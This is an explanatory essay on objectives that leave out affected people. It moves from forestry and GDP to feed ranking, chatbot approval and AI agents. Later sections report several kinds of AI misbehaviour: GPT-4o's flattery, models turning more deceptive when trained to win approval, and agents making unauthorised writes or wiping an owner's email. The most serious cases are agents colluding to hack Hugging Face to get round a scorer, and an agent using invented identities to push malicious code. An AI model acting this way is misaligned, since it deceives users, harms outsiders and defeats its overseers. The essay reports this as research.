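Ecosystems can't complain, so they influence a decision only if someone measures them or speaks for them. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony came to treat forests as a source of timber revenue. In their tables, the foresters counted the wood they could sell but left out the leaves that villagers fed to animals, the bark and resin, the grazing, and most of the plants and wildlife.

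The foresters then remade the forests to fit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted rows of trees of the same age, often Norway spruce. The first crop grew well, partly because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The second crop grew less well, and Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent on many sites. A spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the foresters who made the decision never saw its full result.

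Villagers lost their fodder and firewood almost immediately, an ordinary externality. But the timber harvest depended on the soil, so leaving the soil out eventually reduced the quantity that the foresters wanted to maximise. Scott uses the story as a parable about government simplification, and it isn't evidence of how often single-crop forests fail. It does show that decades of good results on the chosen measure can come from using up something the accounts omit.

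Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces, has a similar gap. If a country fells a forest and sells the timber, the sale raises GDP and nothing is subtracted for the lost forest. Few governments formally maximise GDP, but many judge their policies by how fast it grows.

In 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new System of National Accounts, the international standard for GDP and related statistics. It treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. Running down oil reserves will therefore lower a country's net domestic product, which subtracts such costs, but not its GDP. Many benefits of nature, such as flood protection, are covered by a separate set of ecosystem accounts that the commission adopted in 2021. In 2025, the UN Secretary-General also appointed an expert group to recommend measures that countries could use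 alongside GDP.

### The energy and water behind a prompt

Companies that run AI systems also have to decide what to include in their environmental accounts. Google's August 2025 paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* estimates that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and causes emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of CO2. Counting only the electricity used by AI chips while they are working would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google's estimate therefore covers more than the narrowest available measure, but it still leaves out a good deal.

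| Measure | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | AI chips, other computer parts, idle machines, cooling | Training the model, internet traffic, the user's device |
| Water | Cooling at the data centre | Water used to generate the electricity |
| Carbon | Electricity after deducting clean-energy purchases, making the hardware | The difference between those purchases and the local grid's actual mix |

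Critics, including the engineer Shaolei Ren, objected mainly to what was left out about water and the local grid. Power stations can use a lot of water, and people nearby may have to share the supply whether or not Google counts that use. A company can also buy clean energy in one place while its data centre draws on gas or coal in another.

The French developer Mistral drew the boundary differently in a 2025 life-cycle study. It reported 45 millilitres of water and 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent for a reply of about a page from its Large 2 model. The water figure is about 170 times Google's. Much of the gap probably comes from what each company counted, and the models and reply lengths also differ, so it doesn't show that Mistral is 170 times more wasteful.

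Google's figure is also a median, so it would stay the same if the most demanding prompts became ten times more demanding. A per-prompt figure does not measure total energy use, which also depends on how many prompts people send. Google reported that energy per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, but even that would not reduce the total if the number of prompts grew faster. A company that made this figure its target could improve it by moving work from answering prompts to training, which the figure excludes.

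### Why known omissions persist

The party that sets an objective often gains from what the objective leaves out. Faster deliveries please a platform's customers while couriers bear the risk, and shorter routes please an app's users while residents bear the risk. It is much harder to show that the party left out these risks because it gained from doing so.

Caixin Global reports that staffing firms manage many of the delivery platforms' couriers and take a cut, and that this arrangement reduces the platforms' liability. It therefore weakens one of the few mechanisms that would make a platform pay when a courier is injured. Whether the platforms chose staffing firms to reduce their liability, or set tighter limits because of them, is conjecture.

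Technical difficulty may explain why navigation apps leave out costs to bystanders, but ignorance is no longer a convincing explanation. Officials in western Connecticut have had a plan since 2011 for diverting interstate traffic onto state roads only, and Newtown's police chief says app companies could have it. But Jane Macfarlane, who studies routing at Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM that apps calculate routes too quickly to consider much else. Her colleague Ismaeel Babur added that it is hard to tell a driver who lives or works on a street from one who is only passing through.

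Competition may also lead a company to keep an omission it regrets. An app that kept its users on a congested highway to spare a neighbourhood might lose them to a rival, and a platform that gave couriers more time might lose impatient customers. If so, a rule for the whole industry might work better than an appeal to one firm. This is plausible, but none of these cases tests it.

Meituan relaxed its limits after bad publicity, and Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, reports noticeable progress after Shanghai's government pressed the platforms to change their algorithms. The companies may have acted because the omission had started to hurt them, or because they learned from the publicity and government pressure about a problem they hadn't understood. Records from before the complaints would help distinguish these explanations.

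Boston's presentation listing minimal change among the rejected goals is such a record. It shows that officials knowingly left out disruption, but their other goals, such as better sleep for teenagers and fairer start times, don't suggest that they did so for their own benefit.

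## Clicks, approval and sales as measures of what people want

A navigation app has no data on the villager beside the road, but a social media company records nearly everything its users do on its platform. The company's objective can still leave out their welfare, because a click shows what someone did, not whether they were glad they did it. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and preferences people report "stated". If the two differ, a company that relies on behaviour can serve its users badly even if its only aim is to please them.

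### Impulse and considered judgement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more or may hope the host will take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

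Suppose 100 people see a feed with two posts. One is a clip of strangers shouting at each other on a train. Forty people click on it, and the next day 8 of them say they were glad they watched. The other post explains how to fix a dripping tap. Only 15 people click on it, but 12 are glad they did. Ranking by clicks puts the shouting clip first, even though more people were glad they clicked on the tap post. This ranking gives the 32 people who weren't glad they watched the clip the same weight as the 8 who were.

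Kleinberg and colleagues model a single user session. Each item takes time that would be worth W to the user if spent on something else. Items are worth v on average until the user has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. An item appeals to impulse with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness", and the user then goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

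The expected number of items the user views is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term is the number the user wants, and the second is the number they view after they have had enough. The expected net benefit to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If this is negative, the user foresees it and stays away. In the table, v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, so the user wants two items.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
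|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

A company that measures only session length would see sessions triple in length, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts people to keep consuming it) varies, sessions are always longest when the user gets no net benefit.

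Longer sessions can also be a good sign. With p at 0, raising q to 0.75 doubles the session to four items and doubles the benefit to 8. Raising p to two-thirds instead would also produce four-item sessions, but the benefit would fall to 2. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length.

Sometimes the same change makes content both better and more moreish. Suppose v rises from 3 towards 5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then rises from 4 to 5 as p reaches 0.5, and falls to zero by about p = 0.88, where sessions are longest. Padding can also lengthen sessions, as when a site offers a long series of instructional videos and one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide to welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

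The model treats a person's considered preferences as their real ones. That seems right for someone who keeps spending evenings on an app they mean to delete, but less convincing for someone who says in a survey that they want documentaries and then thoroughly enjoys cartoons.

### What Twitter's algorithm selected

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's feed matched what users said they wanted. Around the time of the study, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

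In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each person. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, because someone who follows angry accounts will have an angry feed under any algorithm. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

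The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers about the chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
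| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but people wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen without it. For tweets in general, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, which suggests that engagement measures what people want tolerably well outside politics.

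Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and fewer tweets came from the other side. Stated preferences therefore also leave out effects on other people, since a person can sincerely want a feed that is unfair to somebody else.

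When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without giving people more tweets from their own side. But they had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, and the algorithm had picked half of them. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study doesn't show lasting effects on opinion either. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political sides over up to three months.

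Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports a similar finding from a later study of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, who first answered a questionnaire about their values. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithm's "For You" feed than posts that matched them. This is weaker evidence of unwanted content than users' own opinions of each tweet, because people can have good reasons to read posts that clash with their values.

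Other researchers have built alternatives to engagement-based feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users weighted the values they wanted their feed to express, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Researchers at Northwestern (2026) compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed using the platform.

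### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A company can also replace one behavioural measure with another. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family, over passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, which the company had previously tried to increase.

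A ranking system needs interactions it can count. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, an early version of Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare without text and 30 for a significant comment, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a post with 20 likes and 10 significant comments would score 320, more than a post with 200 likes, whether the commenters were comforting a bereaved friend or calling one another liars.

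The new measure included conversation, which viewing time had left out, but not whether the conversation benefited anyone. The Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers warned of rising outrage, and that European political parties told the company they had adapted by posting more negative material. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative. These are the parties' own explanations, and parties have other reasons to attack their opponents. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true but doesn't show whether the new ranking made them worse.

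### Approval of a chatbot's answers

Chatbot companies can collect approval about as easily as social media companies collect clicks. Pooling raters' choices can hide a minority with more at stake. Approval can mislead even when everybody agrees, because people usually give it before they know how a chatbot's advice turned out.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become absurdly flattering, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, in a passage that the blogger lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

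OpenAI explained in a longer post that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery (quoted in Willison, 2025, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

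So the safeguard was still in the objective but counted for less. Cross and colleagues' theorem about wrong weights allows for this kind of failure, where adding a useful measure does harm by changing the balance among the others.

Some testers had found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but good results from trials with real users persuaded OpenAI to release it. Those trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people like flattery when they first encounter it, a model trained on their approval will also do well in trials that measure approval.

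OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up reward from those of the other changes. It said it would revise its feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Simulated customers, voters and followers

A sale seems a better sign of approval than a click because the buyer has to pay. But buyers often decide before they have used the product, when most of what they know about it comes from the seller's description. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn to win sales, votes and attention. The title refers to competition in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep up with rivals.

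Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each simulated person compared two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular of two messages and trains the model to write more like the one most of the audience picked. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's written thoughts, which gives it some idea of which parts of a message worked. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but the training objective depended only on the audience's reactions. They later used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for false or harmful content.

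In their main results, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent.

The "sales", "votes" and "engagement" figures measure contests between a trained model and its untrained version. Each gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50. The social media pair comes from one model trained in one way, but the sales pair mixes two training methods and the election pair mixes two models. In the next table, both figures in each pair come from the same model, trained with text feedback.

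| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive or false messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Out of 1,024 items in each test, the number of false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, and the number of misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27. The sales increase is too small to rely on, because GPT-4o's estimates ranged from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent when it checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times.

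Harm did not always rise with success. Llama won more social media contests after text-feedback training, but its rate of false posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. When El and Zou gave the simulated audience demographic profiles instead of biographies, populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation did not. Training for approval can increase dishonesty, but the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

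A simulated audience may also reward writing that real people wouldn't. GPT-4o-mini may prefer writing that resembles its own, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people could use outside knowledge to penalise invented claims. They checked one result with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. This closely matches the simulation and suggests that the gain in persuasiveness was real, but it doesn't show that people would tolerate the falsehoods if they noticed them.

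One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. A real customer might notice the error when the case arrived and return it. The simulation ended when the customer chose, so returns and complaints could not correct the model. A false claim about a candidate or a bombing may never prompt a similar correction, even outside a simulation.

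### Harm that arrives after the rating

An honest answer that pleases the user can still do harm later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that training chatbots on ratings of single replies leaves out the effects of using them for months or years, a problem it calls "alignment myopia".

Suppose a student asks for help with an equation. One reply gives the complete solution and another asks which step is causing trouble. The student may well rate the complete solution higher, hand in perfect homework and later fail the exam. Because students give these ratings before the exam, collecting more of them wouldn't reveal the problem.

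Denton and colleagues review research on thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being and people's sense of control over their lives. In one year-long study, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Other research suggests that when a chatbot flatters someone during a quarrel, that person may feel less responsible for it and less willing to make up. The other person in the quarrel is an indirect stakeholder and does not rate the chatbot's reply.

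The same review also covers benefits, including relief from loneliness, practice for difficult conversations and better learning with carefully designed tutoring systems. Denton and colleagues accept that training methods aren't the only cause of the risks. Much of the research concerns AI use in general, so it can't establish that a chatbot trained on long-term outcomes would do better. Measuring those outcomes would also be slow, and a developer who waited a year to learn whether answers had helped people would probably have replaced the model by then.

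### The case for behavioural data

Companies can collect large amounts of behavioural data cheaply and without interrupting anyone. Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, which makes them hard to use for predicting whether a particular person will value a particular post. Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their survey answers, partly because the answers can predict behaviour poorly.

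Surveys have biases too. People may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or get tired and stop paying attention. Milli and colleagues asked each person about roughly twenty tweets and excluded participants who failed attention checks, but they could not rule out fatigue. An immediate survey, like a thumbs-up button, can also miss delayed consequences because it records how someone feels before they occur.

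People think more carefully about some actions than others. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users decide on reflection whether to visit a service, but impulse affects how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, the company has a warning it would miss by measuring only session length. Return visits can also mislead, since people may keep returning to a service they dislike because their friends are there.

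Few critics of engagement ranking want companies to discard behavioural data. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve user retention, so asking people what they want need not hurt business. Engagement still dominates the rankings, partly because platforms have much more engagement data to learn from.

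Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small survey to find out where behaviour is a reliable guide to what people want. If satisfaction rises with session length for cookery videos, a company can reasonably use viewing data to choose among them. If satisfaction rises for the first few news clips and then falls, the clips are probably valuable but also hard to stop watching, and the company might help people stop sooner. A few thousand answers could be enough to tell these two kinds of content apart, though far too few to rank every post.

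## AI agents judged by task success

An AI agent acts directly, so it has more ways to harm people its objective leaves out than a social media feed, which can only show people posts and leave them to decide how to respond. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase.

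Subtracting reward for a broken vase wouldn't stop the robot from shorting out a socket or damaging the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility. More generally, an objective about one part of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent might then cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of negative side effects. A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task didn't require and its objective doesn't measure.

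The parcel firm's cost rule also left out sleep. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This seems right for vases and walls, but it is less convincing where the existing arrangement is unfair, as Boston's old school timetable was.

Several researchers have proposed penalizing AI agents for side effects. Avoiding side effects can be seen as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, since there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that an effect may be good for one party and bad for another, so these penalties leave open whose view of the effect should count.

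### From advice to action

Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as machines moved from making recommendations to controlling things directly. Language models have since made that move. An AI agent here means a language model connected to tools that let it carry out several steps by itself, such as sending messages, editing files or spending money.

A user can delete a tactless email that a chatbot drafts, but an agent may send one before the user has read it. The recipient, an indirect stakeholder, has no chance to object. An agent also has far more options than a conventional optimiser. The parcel firm could have checked all four of its plans for noise, but nobody can check everything an agent might do with an email account and a command line.

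Developers usually judge agents by whether they finish the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting, and the agent does so but also notifies 40 people who weren't invited. A test that checks only the meeting's new time will record a success.

### Measuring unauthorised effects

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark that checks for such extra actions. It contains 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets (records of customer problems or technical faults). Each task comes with a list of the "writes" the user has authorised, where a write is any action that changes something. Collateral damage is then

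CD = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit).

W is the set of writes the agent successfully made, A_explicit is the set of writes the task authorises, and A_implicit is a small set of permitted bookkeeping writes, such as marking an email as read when replying to it. The backslash means "except for", so collateral damage is every write in W that is in neither A_explicit nor A_implicit.

A program extracts the writes from a log of the agent's actions and replays them on a copy of the simulated office. It checks whether the result meets the user's goal and, separately, whether each write was authorised. These checks don't use a language model, so anyone with the logs can reproduce them.

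In one task from a benchmark with four kinds of trap, the user asks for a reply to a client's urgent complaint. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply but also commented on the company's internal ticket about the same fault. They met the goal, but the benchmark counts the comment as collateral damage.

| Trap | Example request | Unauthorised action | Runs with collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
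| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email | Choosing between two matching emails without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on a linked ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Answering an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move a review to 11 a.m. | Sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

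Each model attempted every task once, making 2,211 runs in total. The agents met the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2 per cent. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8 per cent also caused collateral damage, and a test of task success alone would have passed those damaging runs.

That last figure depends heavily on ambiguous tasks, which supplied 192 of the 252 runs that combined success with collateral damage. The right response to an ambiguous task is to ask a question, so there is no goal to check and the benchmark counts the goal as met by default. On the other tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs, or 4.1 per cent, caused collateral damage.

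The published counts also imply that 85 of the 239 failed runs on clear tasks (36 per cent) caused collateral damage. So on clear tasks, success was a fairly good sign that the agent had caused no collateral damage. This makes sense because an agent that answers the wrong email both fails the task and makes an unauthorised write.

The ambiguity result is more troubling because every model was instructed to ask a concise question if a request was ambiguous. When the ambiguity involved linked items, such as emails in one thread or meetings in a series, the models acted without asking in 76.1 per cent of runs. Stating a requirement in the instructions therefore didn't ensure that the agents followed it.

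The models differed much more in collateral damage than in success. The table shows six of the 11.

| Model | Goal met | Collateral damage | Collateral damage visible to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
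| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 2.5% |

The highest rate of collateral damage is 4.7 times the lowest. Some of that gap reflects caution, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also asked the most unnecessary questions, in 17.3 per cent of runs on clear tasks. A company choosing between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 by task success would have seen a difference of only half a percentage point, but DeepSeek caused collateral damage about three times as often.

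### What authorisation leaves out

SABENCH records whether the user authorised a write, but not whether the write hurt anyone. An unauthorised but helpful comment on an internal ticket counts as one run with collateral damage, and so does a confidential email to the wrong customer. If only writes visible outside the organisation are counted, the overall rate of collateral damage falls from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent.

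People also disagree about which writes a user has authorised. Three annotators judged 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In the other six cases, the majority thought the user had authorised a write that the benchmark flagged, so the benchmark's rule is probably a little stricter than most people's.

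Authorised actions can also do harm. If a clinic manager tells an agent to cancel all of Friday's appointments and it does, a benchmark of this kind will give it a perfect score, however badly the patients needed to be seen. Limiting an agent to what the user permits protects other people only if the user has thought of them.

SABENCH also probably overstates how much asking first reduces task success. In a follow-up with 115 of the tasks, an instruction to stop and ask before risky writes cut GPT-5.4's collateral damage from 18.3 to 5.2 per cent, but its success rate fell from 95.7 to 79.1 per cent. Two other models showed a similar pattern. The benchmark doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation, so an agent that asks a sensible question never gets an answer, whereas a real user could reply "yes, go ahead" and the agent would finish the task.

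### Whom the agent serves

An authorised-writes list depends on the agent being able to tell whose authorisation matters. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found that agents often could not. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, file storage and command-line access, and could talk to people on the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

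In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. After she pressed Ash and twice approved a drastic alternative, it wiped its own email setup. This cut off its owner's email service, and the owner had to reinstall the setup. The email she wanted deleted was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

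In another case, an agent refused to give someone other than its owner a social security number that appeared in an email. When the same person asked for the whole email, the agent provided it, including the social security number, bank details and medical information.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a "stakeholder model", meaning a coherent representation of whom they serve, whom they deal with, whom their actions may affect and what they owe to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. The setup files named an owner, but the agents had no reliable way to verify who was giving an instruction. Direct stakeholders can therefore lose out as well as bystanders, as Ash's owner did.

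The study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates, and that a single counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. The software was at an early stage, the agents had unusually wide permissions, and the researchers were deliberately looking for failures. The agents also resisted some attempts, refusing to forge an email's sender or alter stored messages.

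Attributing these failures to a missing stakeholder model is also an interpretation, and nobody compared agents with and without such a model. The agents' grasp of stakeholders may be unreliable rather than absent, since they did sometimes distinguish between people. One agent refused a non-owner's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, although it gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

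### Incidents during evaluations in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another such organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents gained access to private data belonging to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

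Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its hacking challenges. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, which tested seven models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it.

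Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and tested them without their usual cybersecurity filters, so the incident doesn't show how often the public versions behave this way. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI recorded, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

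Wiener thought people could often stop a badly directed machine if it was slow enough. AISI stopped its test within an hour of receiving an alert, but the most serious incident had taken place over 34.5 hours.

### Does an incomplete score explain the incidents?

The indifference argument fits these cases quite well. The tests gave credit for completing a hacking challenge but not for leaving outsiders alone. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. AISI similarly said the deception in its test emerged while an agent persistently looked for ways to complete its task.

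Ignorance, rather than a flawed objective, may explain some incidents. Mint describes a separate test in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website. OpenAI said the model had mistaken the site for part of the simulation. A better objective wouldn't have corrected that mistake. But ignorance doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack, because the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that an agent in AISI's test noted in its log that the consequences were real, and carried on.

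The Hugging Face attack also involved what Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and they broke into another company's systems partly to get round that check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never set it up. Solvable tasks would have removed much of the reason to cheat, even if the score still left out effects on outsiders.

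Some agents took risks that could have ruined their attempts to gather information for the group, and METR found a general inclination to help "peers". This suggests the agents were also not simply maximising their own scores. Helping would not hurt an agent whose score was already beyond saving, but a purely self-interested agent would have nothing to gain from it.

Containment also failed, since the agents could reach outside systems. Working containment would have protected Hugging Face regardless of what the objective left out. After its own incident, AISI announced tighter network controls and monitoring designed to catch unsanctioned activity earlier.

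The largest gap in the explanation is training. A test score doesn't by itself shape a model's behaviour, so the indifference argument must also assume that earlier training rewarded finishing tasks and gave too little weight to everyone else. That is plausible, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Developers could test the assumption by training two agents that are identical except that one loses reward for harming outsiders, then giving both the same impossible tasks in a sealed simulation. If both attacked outsiders equally often, the missing penalty would probably not be the main cause.

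## Finding out who and what is missing

Before a developer can penalise an agent for harming outsiders, someone has to work out who those outsiders are and what would hurt them. Boston's planners had to do this for parents, and the parcel firm has to do it for sleeping households. Designers can draw up lists, interview people, let people train part of the system or write formal assessments, but each of these methods misses some people.

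### Mapping stakeholders

Value sensitive design is a method for taking account of what matters to everyone a technology affects. Batya Friedman and her co-workers have developed it since the 1990s. Designers list the direct and indirect stakeholders and what each group might gain or lose. They then interview, survey or observe members of those groups and examine which features of the design help or harm the things people value. They often revise the list based on what they learn.

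In *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and colleagues applied the method to a camera that filmed a public plaza and showed the live picture on a large screen in an office overlooking the plaza. The people in the office were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza were indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed another 120 from both groups. Most wanted some privacy even in public, and more women than men had concerns. A designer who asked only the office staff would have heard only from the people whose privacy was least affected.

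The designers end up with a list of groups and some evidence of what each one cares about, but the list can still leave out people they never thought of. The category of indirect stakeholders can also grow until it includes almost everybody. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) note in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* that critics worry such a broad category neglects people who are already marginalised.

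### Several measures, and people's own accounts

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) propose three remedies for organisations that depend too heavily on one metric: using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of stakeholders, including those the system affects most.

Several measures are harder to game than one. For example, the law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and contribution to the community. Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing such a list to a single score. A committee can follow that advice, but software that ranks thousands of options needs some rule for combining the measures.

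Qualitative accounts matter because nobody can know in advance everything that will happen to people, or which measures would detect it. In the 2000s, England set targets for waiting times in hospital emergency departments. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. Some hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances or cancelled scheduled operations to free staff. A survey of emergency patients could reveal the queues but not the cancelled operations, because the patients whose operations were cancelled never came to the emergency department.

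Thomas and Uminsky want stakeholders to help develop the measures from the start. They recommend questions from an ethics toolkit from the Markkula Center, such as whose interests the designers have assumed without asking and who will be indirectly affected. They also point to Diverse Voices, a method for getting under-represented groups' feedback on technology policy.

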